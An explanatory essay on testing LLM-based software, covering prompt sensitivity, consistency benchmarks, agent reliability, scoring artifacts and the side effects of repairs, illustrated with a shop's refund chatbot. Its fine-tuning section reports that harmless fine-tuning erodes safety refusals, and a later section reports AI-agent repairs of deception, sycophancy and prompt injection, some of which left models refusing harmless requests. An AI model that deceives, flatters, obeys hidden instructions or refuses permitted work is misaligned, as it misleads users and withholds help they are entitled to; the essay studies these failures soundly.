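Bach can't explain why Gemma denied the egg in response to the hard prompt, and he invites readers to try. Overlap with the recipes Gemma was told to ignore doesn't seem to explain it. Egg is in two of those recipes, but flour and salt are in all three, and Gemma didn't deny them. More generally, according to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), researchers still don't know why prompts with the same meaning can produce completely different outputs.

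The models were already old when Bach published. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and OpenAI had released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4.1, two months before Bach's publication. GPT-4.1 did far better than the other three models, and Bach told a commenter that it was "substantially reliable" at this task compared with them. The experiment is good evidence that a model can be fragile in unexpected ways, but it used only one short text, so it says little about how often this happens. Bach agrees that such results are hard to generalise.

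### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Newer models get most easy questions right, so testers need a stricter measure to see where the models are still inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models, including the latest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change surface details, such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but keep the same logic and difficulty.

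Each model answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers, or the chance of being right on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct. If the model was right *c* times, this is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try but 5/15, or 33%, on four. Kelly and colleagues multiply the stricter scores of a family's four questions to get the family's score, which is the chance that all 16 drawn tries are correct.

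| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | Four tries at each of four related questions, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences between models on a single try become large ones when a model has to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points in the first column and 29.4 in the last. Refusals account for 4.4 points of that, because the benchmark counts refusing to answer a harmless question as a failure.

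The columns also help separate the two kinds of inconsistency. GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost the same on one try as on four, so it nearly always gets a question either right every time or wrong every time. A tester would therefore learn more about this model by changing a question slightly than by repeating it, which would reveal very little. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

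When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family, it usually got the other three questions right on all six tries. This was true of 61% to 85% of such families, depending on the model. A model may always get a question wrong because it lacks an ability, but it should then tend to fail the whole family, which was unusual.

The variants differ in more than wording, however, and some have different correct answers from the original. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the logic was the same but gave only the original questions to people, so it is unclear whether people would also find that variant harder.

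The models sometimes reacted too little to a change. In about 8% of wrong answers, the question had altered a key detail, but the model solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. Tests therefore need to include both changes that should affect the answer and changes that should not.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to fix them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

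Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one of an earlier set of models fail, so these scores don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. "Easy" is also relative, since individual people working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try.

### Consistency in longer tasks

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, has more chances to go wrong than a model answering one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent did every task five times as originally worded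 and also tried five paraphrases of it.

Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. An agent that can do exactly 60% of the tasks, and does those every time, gets a perfect score. An agent that succeeds three times out of five on every task has the same accuracy and scores 0.04. The first agent is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which jobs to keep away from it. (With only five runs, an agent that succeeded purely by chance half the time would average 0.2 rather than 0, so low scores look slightly better than they should.) Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in this calculation after posting the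 first version of the paper in February 2026.

They also measured whether the agent took similar steps and used similar amounts of resources each time. The resource score is e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of the amount used divided by its mean, averaged over several kinds of resource. If resource use typically varies by half its mean, the score is 0.61. Overall consistency is the average of the scores for outcomes, steps and resources.

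Robustness to wording is the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original instructions, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The paraphrases imitate how people type, with abbreviations, missing capitals and asides. Rabanser and colleagues calculate similar ratios for faults in the agent's tools and for changes in the format of its data, and average the three. The ratio can miss some fragility. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same and it gets a perfect score.

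Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over two years of new models, the score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

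Most agents coped well with broken tools and reformatted data but had more trouble with reworded instructions. Paraphrasing markedly reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA, while most of the leading models handled it well in customer-service tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misunderstandings are less likely to grow in customer-service tasks because the agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search and drift further from the answer at every step.

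Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model which is always right would need no separate measure of reliability, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that consistency can improve quickly as models get close to always being right. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try error rate fell from 3.2% to 2.2%, while the shortfall on families fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7.6%. However, the margins of error on the family scores overlap slightly, and the improvement may not carry over to realistic tasks, since counting mugs is a much shorter job than changing a flight.

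### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Research on prompt wording began with much weaker models. Rogers and Luccioni's *Position* paper of 2024, a review of common claims about LLMs, cites a 2022 evaluation in which all 30 models were significantly sensitive to the format of the prompt and to the worked examples in it. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that measures how much a model's performance varies when only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing change. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises this work and a later study by Mizrahi and colleagues, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompts could change which model performed best. It also cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% with the worst one.

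In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this apparent fragility came from the scoring. Many benchmarks accept an answer only in a fixed form, such as the letter B. If a new prompt leads the model to write out the correct option in full, a simple program may mark it wrong. Other benchmarks compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of checking a written answer. With either method, the score can change even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

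Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and scored many of the answers twice, once with the usual automatic method and once with an LLM as a judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and assessed whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the automatic method. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with that method and half a percentage point with the judge.

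Model rankings also became steadier. For the four open models on the same questions, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic method already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results. The improvement therefore comes from recognising correct answers, which a careful program can sometimes do as well as an LLM.

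This is a strong objection to the early studies that relied on rigid scoring, but it doesn't explain all of the effect. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, a model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

Hua and colleagues read these figures as further evidence of stability, which is probably right for comparing models on a benchmark. The average barely moves because questions that go wrong under a new template are offset by others that come right. But 27% is a lot for someone who relies on the answer to one particular question. The figure comes from two small models, Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, and newer models may well do better. The models also gave only one answer per template, so some of the changes may have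 been ordinary variation between runs.

The objection applies to the other experiments to different degrees. It is a weak objection to *Humanity's First Exam*, where an LLM judged the answers and a later audit found that only about 3% of those marked wrong might have been acceptable. It also doesn't explain Gemma's egg, since the answers there were either true or false. It applies more to Bach's miss rate, which can count "apple" and "apples" as two ingredients, and to the drops that Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA, which requires an exact match after some tidying of the format. Paraphrasing did less harm on τ-bench, where success depends on whether the agent left the airline's database in the right state.

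An LLM used as the judge can itself be sensitive to how its instructions are worded. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes replacing a judge with a newer Mistral model while keeping the same scoring instructions and 48 test items. The newer model gave most items the same score, and the standard deviation of its scores was about a third of the older model's. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread but hardly affected the older judge. The judge's task in *Flaw or Artifact?* was easier because it only compared each response with a known answer, and its verdicts closely matched those of the human markers. Testers who use a judge for more open-ended work need to try rewording its instructions too.

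## Why a repair can break something else

Suppose a shop's chatbot keeps telling customers that they can return opened video games, which is against the shop's policy. In ordinary code, a programmer could correct the faulty line and look up what else uses it. An LLM has no such line, but the shop can still try to change the chatbot's behaviour, in at least five ways:

| Repair | What changes | What else depends on it | How to look for side effects |
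|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt | The instructions that come before each question | Every answer given under those instructions | Ask a wide range of questions with the old and new prompts |
| Add a filter | Software that blocks or replaces text | Every message that passes through it | Count the harmless messages it blocks |
| Train the model further | All the weights, or a small added set | Everything the model does | Repeat tests of knowledge, skills and safety |
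| Edit weights | Selected weights in a few layers | All text, since every token passes through those layers | Ask about the edited fact, related facts and unrelated ones |
| Steer internal activity | Activations while the model runs | Every concept that shares the same neurons | Compare answers with steering on and off |

Prompts and filters are easy to undo because they don't change the model, but they can still affect answers they weren't meant to affect. In Bach's apple pie experiment, two redundant sentences reversed a model's answer about egg. Bach writes that a prompt leaves behaviour "only sort of molded". A filter that blocks every answer mentioning the return of opened games would also block the correct answer, which is that customers can't return them.

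The toy layer with two neurons and three concepts shows why steering has side effects. On a text about taxes, the layer scores 1 for taxes and −0.5 for cats. If an engineer strengthens the cat concept by adding its pair of activations, (1, 0), the cat score rises to 0.5 and the tax score falls to 0.5. The two scores are now equal, so the next layer cannot use them to distinguish taxes from cats.

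### Harmless training that weakens safety

Companies often fine-tune a model on examples of the work they want it to do. This can make the model more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits this finding to Qi and colleagues (2023) and several later studies. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound. This problem differs from emergent misalignment, which usually follows training on bad answers.

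Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two small open models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. They then measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. They also tested versions that had first received extra safety training, and a cheaper kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The table gives the rates of unsafe answers for Llama-3.1-8B:

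| Version of the model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 examples | After 100, with LoRA | After 5,000, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The version with 256 extra safety examples had a perfect safety score before fine-tuning and the worst one afterwards. A good safety result is therefore weak evidence of how well the safety training will survive the next change. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, although the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost less than 5 points.

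One explanation is that a few of the harmless examples push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples with the least conflict. This screening helped, but the released Llama model still gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time after training on those examples, compared with 76.2% after training on a random selection.

Their explanation is that the model still detects harmful requests but no longer acts on this. They compared the scores of tokens that would begin a refusal with those of tokens that would begin a helpful answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal scores still rose from layer to layer, but the scores for helping rose higher. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe model restored 96.9% of the difference, but a large effect is unsurprising there because the model does very little after its last layer.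 *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

Better evidence comes from how easily the damage can be reversed. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, just 10 safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%. In the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, forcing answers to begin with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. Apologising before every answer would be impractical for a shop's chatbot, but the result suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the model's knowledge of harm. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not establish whether much larger ones are as fragile.

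### Editing a single fact

Weight editing is the closest thing to correcting a line of code. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) lists three aims: the model should give the new answer, keep its unrelated knowledge, and apply the new fact in unfamiliar tasks. The paper calls progress on the third aim "far from satisfactory".

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the most common approach. Suppose researchers want a model to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, when it was really French. They take the model's activity *k* at the last token of her name, just before a chosen matrix of weights *W*. They then work out the output *m* that would lead the model to say "English", and look for a change Δ to the weights that minimises

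Σ ‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *m*‖ + λ Σ ‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *m*‖

The first sum covers the facts to change, and the second covers a sample of facts to keep. The weight λ sets how much the second sum matters. For any other text, with activity *k*′, the edit changes the matrix's output by Δ*k*′. This change is zero only if Δ happens to map *k*′ to zero, and the method checks only the sample.

Even the intended change often fails. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to questions it had got wrong. On average, the edited model answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, but the usual tests gave success rates of about 96%. Those tests give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each new one, and stop it once its answer is as long as the correct one. One edited model correctly named the first winner of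 the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating the name, which such a test would count as a success.

Liu and colleagues found that edited models often gave the new answer even when a negation made it wrong. Models edited to give Danielle Darrieux's mother language as English still tended to say "English" when asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After editing with a method called MEMIT, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary questions in one dataset and to 69.4% of the negated ones. The edit seems to have linked "Darrieux" to "English" largely regardless of the words in between. Liu and colleagues describe this as a complete collapse on all four of their datasets, but on one of them Llama gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated questions.

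Edits can also fail to update related facts, or damage facts that should stay the same. If an edit gives someone a new sister, the model's answers should also reflect that the sister has a sibling. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods that change weights got fewer than half of the related facts right in the original study of these "ripple effects". *SUIT* (2025) describes a later test of 100 edits about well-known subjects, in which MEMIT scored 18.8% on facts that follow logically from the edit and 7.4% on preserving facts that should have stayed the same. A newer method, AlphaEdit, preserved all of the facts that should have stayed the same but scored only 21% on the logical consequences.

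In tests by Yang and colleagues, single edits had only minor effects on unrelated questions, but the damage built up. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, all but one of the methods were nearly unusable, with an average success rate of 9.3%. New edits also undid earlier ones.

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) looked for damage that the usual tests would miss. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B using a gentle form of LoRA, then asked the model about facts that the edits had not touched. Its MMLU score stayed at 62.75%. But when a search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question, its accuracy was 47.1%, down from 59.2% before the edits. This was a stress test, since real searches rarely return such a difficult mixture. A random weight change of about the same size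 barely affected how well the model judged conflicting evidence, so the loss seems to come from the editing itself. For the shop, correcting a thousand product details could make the chatbot worse at using the returns policy it retrieves.

More alarmingly, Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while the standard checks showed 100% success on the edited facts and nothing unusual on the unrelated ones. *HoReN* (2026) reports a method that scores well on all the standard measures through 50,000 edits. That is a big improvement on older methods, but Anand's failing models also looked fine on the same kinds of measures.

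### Right answers that turn wrong

Developers usually make many changes at once and release a new version of the model. The new version may have a higher average score and still get questions wrong that the old one got right. Researchers call each of these a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that become wrong:

NFR = P(new answer wrong | old answer right)

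Suppose a model's score on 1,000 questions rises from 800 to 850. It may have gained 50 correct answers and lost none, or gained 90 and lost 40. The score is the same either way, but in the second case 5% of the answers users could rely on before are now wrong.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Another question was how much a teacher earns in a week from 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425, but Qwen3 answered $2,925, the total from counting only one weekday's classes plus Saturday's.

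On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the model, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of those solutions, or at least 8%. But the models were small and answered each problem only once, at temperature zero, so some of these flips may reflect sensitivity to details rather than a lost ability.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip. The new model's confidence was the most useful signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal worked best for every task and update, and computing most of them requires access to the models' internals.

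Developers can reduce negative flips if they know which answers they want to keep. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as training the new model to imitate the old one or keeping both and choosing between their answers. One approach limits the flip rate during training, but the limit covers only the questions the developer has collected.

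### Where to stop retesting

Bach argues that fixing a problem in generative AI creates a "massive and unbounded regression testing problem". The evidence mostly supports this. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions changed how models responded to dangerous requests, and editing facts changed how a model judged documents about other facts. A tester who checked only the repair's intended effect would probably have missed both changes.

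The usual response is to run a fixed test set before and after each change. When a new failure appears, the team can add a test for it, as OpenAI promised to do for sycophancy. This helps stop known faults from coming back, but it doesn't warn of new ones. Teams can learn more from the same tests by comparing results question by question, because the average can hide losses.

Researchers are also looking for ways to predict where the damage will spread. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that editing one fact can affect seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents similarly. It measures this similarity for pairs of facts, which could help testers decide what to check first. The result resembles a programmer's list of dependencies, but it is incomplete and shows only likely side effects among the facts that someone has thought to compare.

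### Ten failures reduced by AI agents

Bolton and Bach put the point more strongly, writing in their slides that "we can't fix machine learning models at their core". The best evidence against this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.

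The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, but the gains were often partial. For sycophancy, the best method closed an average of 26.4% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect scores across several tests. The gains also carried over to a test the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Training against a single test was much less useful. Chen and colleagues had agents work on one test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other tests of the same failure, so performance on the last one got worse.

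To check for side effects, the researchers used 300 knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. MMLU scores stayed the same or rose for eight of the ten repairs. Mathematics scores fell for three, by 10 points in the worst case. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them.

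All ten repairs lowered the score but still passed, because the check can't detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A model that follows 70% of 200 instructions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the intervals before and after a repair overlap until the score has fallen by nearly 13 points. Any one drop could be chance, but ten out of ten would be an unlikely coincidence. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

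The main experiment also treated one failure at a time, so a repair for deception could have made the model more sycophantic without anyone noticing. The researchers therefore had agents work on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. An AI auditor held 548 difficult conversations with each repaired model. Of the 340 repairs scored on the smaller model, 116 improved all ten behaviours, and only two made any significantly worse.

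The more serious side effect was that the models refused harmless requests. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected repairs had this problem. The best repair that passed scored 21.6, and the best rejected one scored 48.0, so the largest safety gains came from models that had become less helpful. The researchers caught this because they expected it and tested for it.

### What remains of the claim

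Changing a model's weights can reliably improve a behaviour, so "can't fix at their core" is wrong if it means that nobody can do this. The agents did it for ten failures, and Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples. Such improvements are not limited to small models. In an early trial by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

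Bolton and Bach also say that such models "cannot be easily repaired or hardened against surprising regression bugs". The claim about repair now looks too strong for failures that people can measure, since half an hour of training can make a real difference, but the claim about regression bugs is much better supported. In the August study, every repair of the neighbours of instruction-following came with a lower score for instruction-following itself, and the researchers warn that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure.

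The defensible version of radical fragility is therefore about what developers can know of a repair's effects. They can change a model's behavior and show that a known failure has become less common, but they can't yet isolate the part of the model responsible and show that the rest will behave as before. The shop can train its chatbot to stop offering refunds on opened games, and a few hundred test questions would show whether the training had worked. Nobody could give the shop a complete list of the other answers that had changed.

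## What one passed test tells the tester

A passed test shows that a system gave an acceptable output for one input on one occasion. Testers nearly always want to conclude more than that. The shop, for example, wants to infer from a few hundred test questions how its chatbot treats every customer. How much testers can infer beyond the tested cases depends on what else they know about the system, and a very simple rule shows why.

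### Two tests of a refund rule

Suppose the shop gives refunds on products that customers return within 30 days of buying them. In ordinary software this rule can be a single comparison that approves the refund if `days <= 30` and refuses it otherwise. A tester tries 30 and 31, and the program approves the first refund and refuses the second. Most testers would then accept that the program is also right about 12 and 200, which nobody has tried.

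The two results don't justify this by themselves. A program could approve or refuse each of the 366 inputs from 0 to 365 days, so there are 2^366 possible patterns of answers. The two tests rule out three quarters of them, which leaves 2^364, a number with 110 digits. Half of the remaining patterns give the wrong answer for day 12.

Reading the code rules out the other possibilities. The code makes a single comparison, so the program approves up to some cut-off and refuses after it, and 30 is the only whole-number cut-off that fits both test results. The tests are still useful because the program might not be running the version of the line that the tester read.

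Testing theory has a name for the step from day 30 to day 12. The uniformity assumption is the assumption that if one member of a group of inputs passes, the rest of the group would pass too. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, state it formally. In simplified notation, for a group *G*,

passes(*t*) ⇒ passes(*u*), for every *t* and *u* in *G*

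The refund rule has two such groups, days 0 to 30 and days 31 to 365, and the tester can believe each is uniform because the comparison is visible.

The idea goes back to Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, who proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. The proof is useful only if someone can show that the tests are reliable, roughly in the sense that the untried inputs would behave like the tried ones. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, write the whole inference as

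hypotheses + success of the tests ⇒ correctness

A tester who makes stronger hypotheses needs fewer tests. At one extreme, a tester who assumes the program is correct needs none. Bernot and colleagues complain that testers usually leave their hypotheses unstated, and want them written down next to the tests. If every test passes and the program is still wrong, at least one hypothesis was false.

### Hamlet and Taylor's doubts

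The uniformity assumption can fail in ordinary code too. For example, a programmer might deal with one corrupted record by making the program refuse every refund on day 12. The group from 0 to 30 would then contain a failure that a test at 30 would miss. A tester could put day 12 in its own group, but only after learning about the exception.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990) argue in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that dividing inputs into groups may not make testing any easier if a group mixes successes and failures. Showing that every group is uniform would solve this problem, but it amounts to proving the program correct, which makes the tests unnecessary. They compare someone who draws the groups after finding a fault to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow.

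They also calculate that a typical set of tests, with one passed test in each of 100 groups, lets a tester be highly confident only that the program fails less than about 1 time in 25. A program that failed 1 time in 25 would still pass 100 random tests nearly 2% of the time. Choosing the groups cleverly doesn't make up for the small number of tests.

Hamlet and Taylor still think that groups are essential for finding faults. They recommend concentrating on code that is likely to be wrong, such as a routine by the least experienced programmer or one that failed an inspection. But tests meant to build confidence have to resemble everyday use. Days 30 and 31 are good places to look for a programmer's slip, although few customers come in on those days.

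These doubts arise even with ordinary programs. Algorithmic obscurity takes away the usual remedy, which is to check the code for an exception on day 12.

### The same rule in a prompt

Now suppose the shop replaces the program with an LLM assistant. In the system prompt, the shop instructs it to approve refunds up to 30 days after purchase and refuse them after that. A tester writes that they bought a kettle 30 days ago and want a refund, and the assistant approves it. The tester changes 30 to 31, and the assistant refuses.

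These results show that the assistant can apply the rule on both sides of the boundary, at least with this wording, but not that it uses anything like an internal comparison with 30. Testers try boundaries because programmers make mistakes there, but a learned procedure may be weak elsewhere. The assistant might handle 30 and 31 correctly because the prompt contains the number 30, then go wrong with a customer who bought a kettle on 30 January and returns it on 1 March, which is 30 days later in most years and 31 in a leap year.

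Anyone can send 366 messages, one for each day, and check all the answers. But the old program received a number, while the assistant receives whatever the customer writes. With 20 ways of giving the date, 10 kinds of product, 5 languages and 10 reasons for the return, 366 days become 3.66 million messages, and real customers will write things that are not on any of these lists.

Even for the two tested messages, a pass doesn't guarantee the same result next time. Gaudel and Le Gall point out that passing every possible test once would prove a program correct only if the program is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. They add that "a totally erratic system, or a diabolic one" could pass a set of tests and fail later. Testers can sometimes check such assumptions in ordinary software by analysing the source code, but the assistant's source code doesn't contain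 the procedure that decides on refunds.

Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, take variation within a single test case as the main difference between testing LLM-based software and testing older machine learning. An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture, so its testers look at variation between pictures. They ran DroidAgent, a program that operates Android apps, ten times with each of two models on the task of creating a set of flashcards. It succeeded once with GPT-3.5 and nine times with GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the example shows the risk of testing once, because a tester who ran each model a single time could have seen both pass and recorded the same result for them.

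(The paper's sample test for this task also shows what readable code is good for. It requires fewer than 20 actions, but GPT-3.5's successful run took exactly 20 and would therefore fail. Anyone can spot this from the comparison, without running the test.)

They propose that a test of an LLM should usually combine several runs into one verdict, using a rule that suits the requirement. The shop might fail the assistant if it promises a forbidden refund even once, but accept an occasional slightly curt answer. They also treat the model, its settings and the prompt as part of the system under test, so changing any of them creates a new system, and the passes at 30 and 31 would apply only to the old one.

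### Readable or obscure, stable or fragile

Obscurity and fragility each make it harder to generalise from a test, but either one alone leaves the tester a way forward. Four versions of the refund system show this:

| | Stable | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | Code with one comparison. Two tests and a look at the code cover every day. | Code with 40 points at which the answer changes. The code shows where they are, so 80 tests cover both sides of each. |
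| **Obscure** | A sealed program that is certain to change its answer only once as the days increase. Nine tests find the cut-off. | An assistant whose answer can change with the wording, for reasons nobody can read. A test covers little beyond the message tried. |

The readable but fragile program might contain years of special offers and holiday extensions. Moving a purchase by one day can easily reverse its answer, but the tester can see every date where this happens. The tester therefore has to run more tests than for the simple program, but knows how many are enough.

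With the obscure but stable program, the tester can infer results for days they haven't tested. If the program approves day 20, it must also approve day 12. The tester can start in the middle of the year and halve the remaining range with each test. There are 367 possible cut-offs, including never approving and always approving, so nine tests are enough to establish what the program does for every day, though not how it works.

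However, the tester needs a reason to believe in the stability. That reason could be a design that allows only one change, or the physics of a device. A few passed tests can't provide it, because they would still pass if there were one more change between the tested cases.

If a system is fragile but readable, a tester can find the breaks by reading its procedure. If it is obscure but stable, the tester can infer how it behaves between tested cases. Neither method works on a system that is both obscure and fragile, because there is no readable procedure and there may be breaks between the tested cases. This is the strongest reason for considering Bach and Bolton's two ideas together.

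Real systems differ by degree. Interpretability researchers have found some readable parts in LLMs, such as the entries that one model uses for adding digits, and the best models handle most rewordings. An LLM assistant may therefore be some way from the worst case in the table, but a tester who has seen it pass only two tests can't tell how far.

### Why good generalisation is only a partial answer

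One could object that this makes LLMs sound much worse than they are. People use them because they regularly handle new wordings. A leading model that gets days 30 and 31 right would almost certainly get day 12 right too, and a tester who doubted this would be ignoring a great deal of experience.

The objection is right about day 12. But the tester's confidence in that case comes mostly from how similar models have done on similar tasks, and it would be nearly as high without the two tests. How much a test adds to that confidence depends on whether failures cluster.

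Suppose a model fails 8 of 400 questions, which are divided into 100 groups of four related questions. If the failures fill two whole groups, testing one question per group finds both, and a pass guarantees that the model will answer the other three questions in that group correctly. If the failures are in eight different groups, a pass is almost useless as evidence about the rest of the group, because the model's chance of failing each of the other three questions is 2.04%, compared with 2% before the test. The model generalises equally well in both cases, with 98% of its answers correct.

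The best models' mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* look more like the scattered case, since a model that failed one question usually got the three related ones right. Failures in ordinary use could be distributed differently, but these questions were easy and their variants deliberately similar, so the uniformity assumption should have had a good chance of holding.

Good generalisation therefore supports a claim about average performance. That may be enough for a shop that can afford a few mistaken refunds. It is less reassuring if customers tell each other about a wording that gets refunds after 30 days, because a rare failure could then become common.

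A weaker version of the uniformity assumption fits such claims better. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) begin with the example of a car's braking system. A tester might divide its speeds into ranges and assume that two speeds in the same range, such as 35 km/h and 72 km/h, give the same test result. For systems that learn from examples, Wiesbrock and Großmann assume only that every input in a group is equally likely to cause a failure, and they advise dividing the groups further until this seems true.

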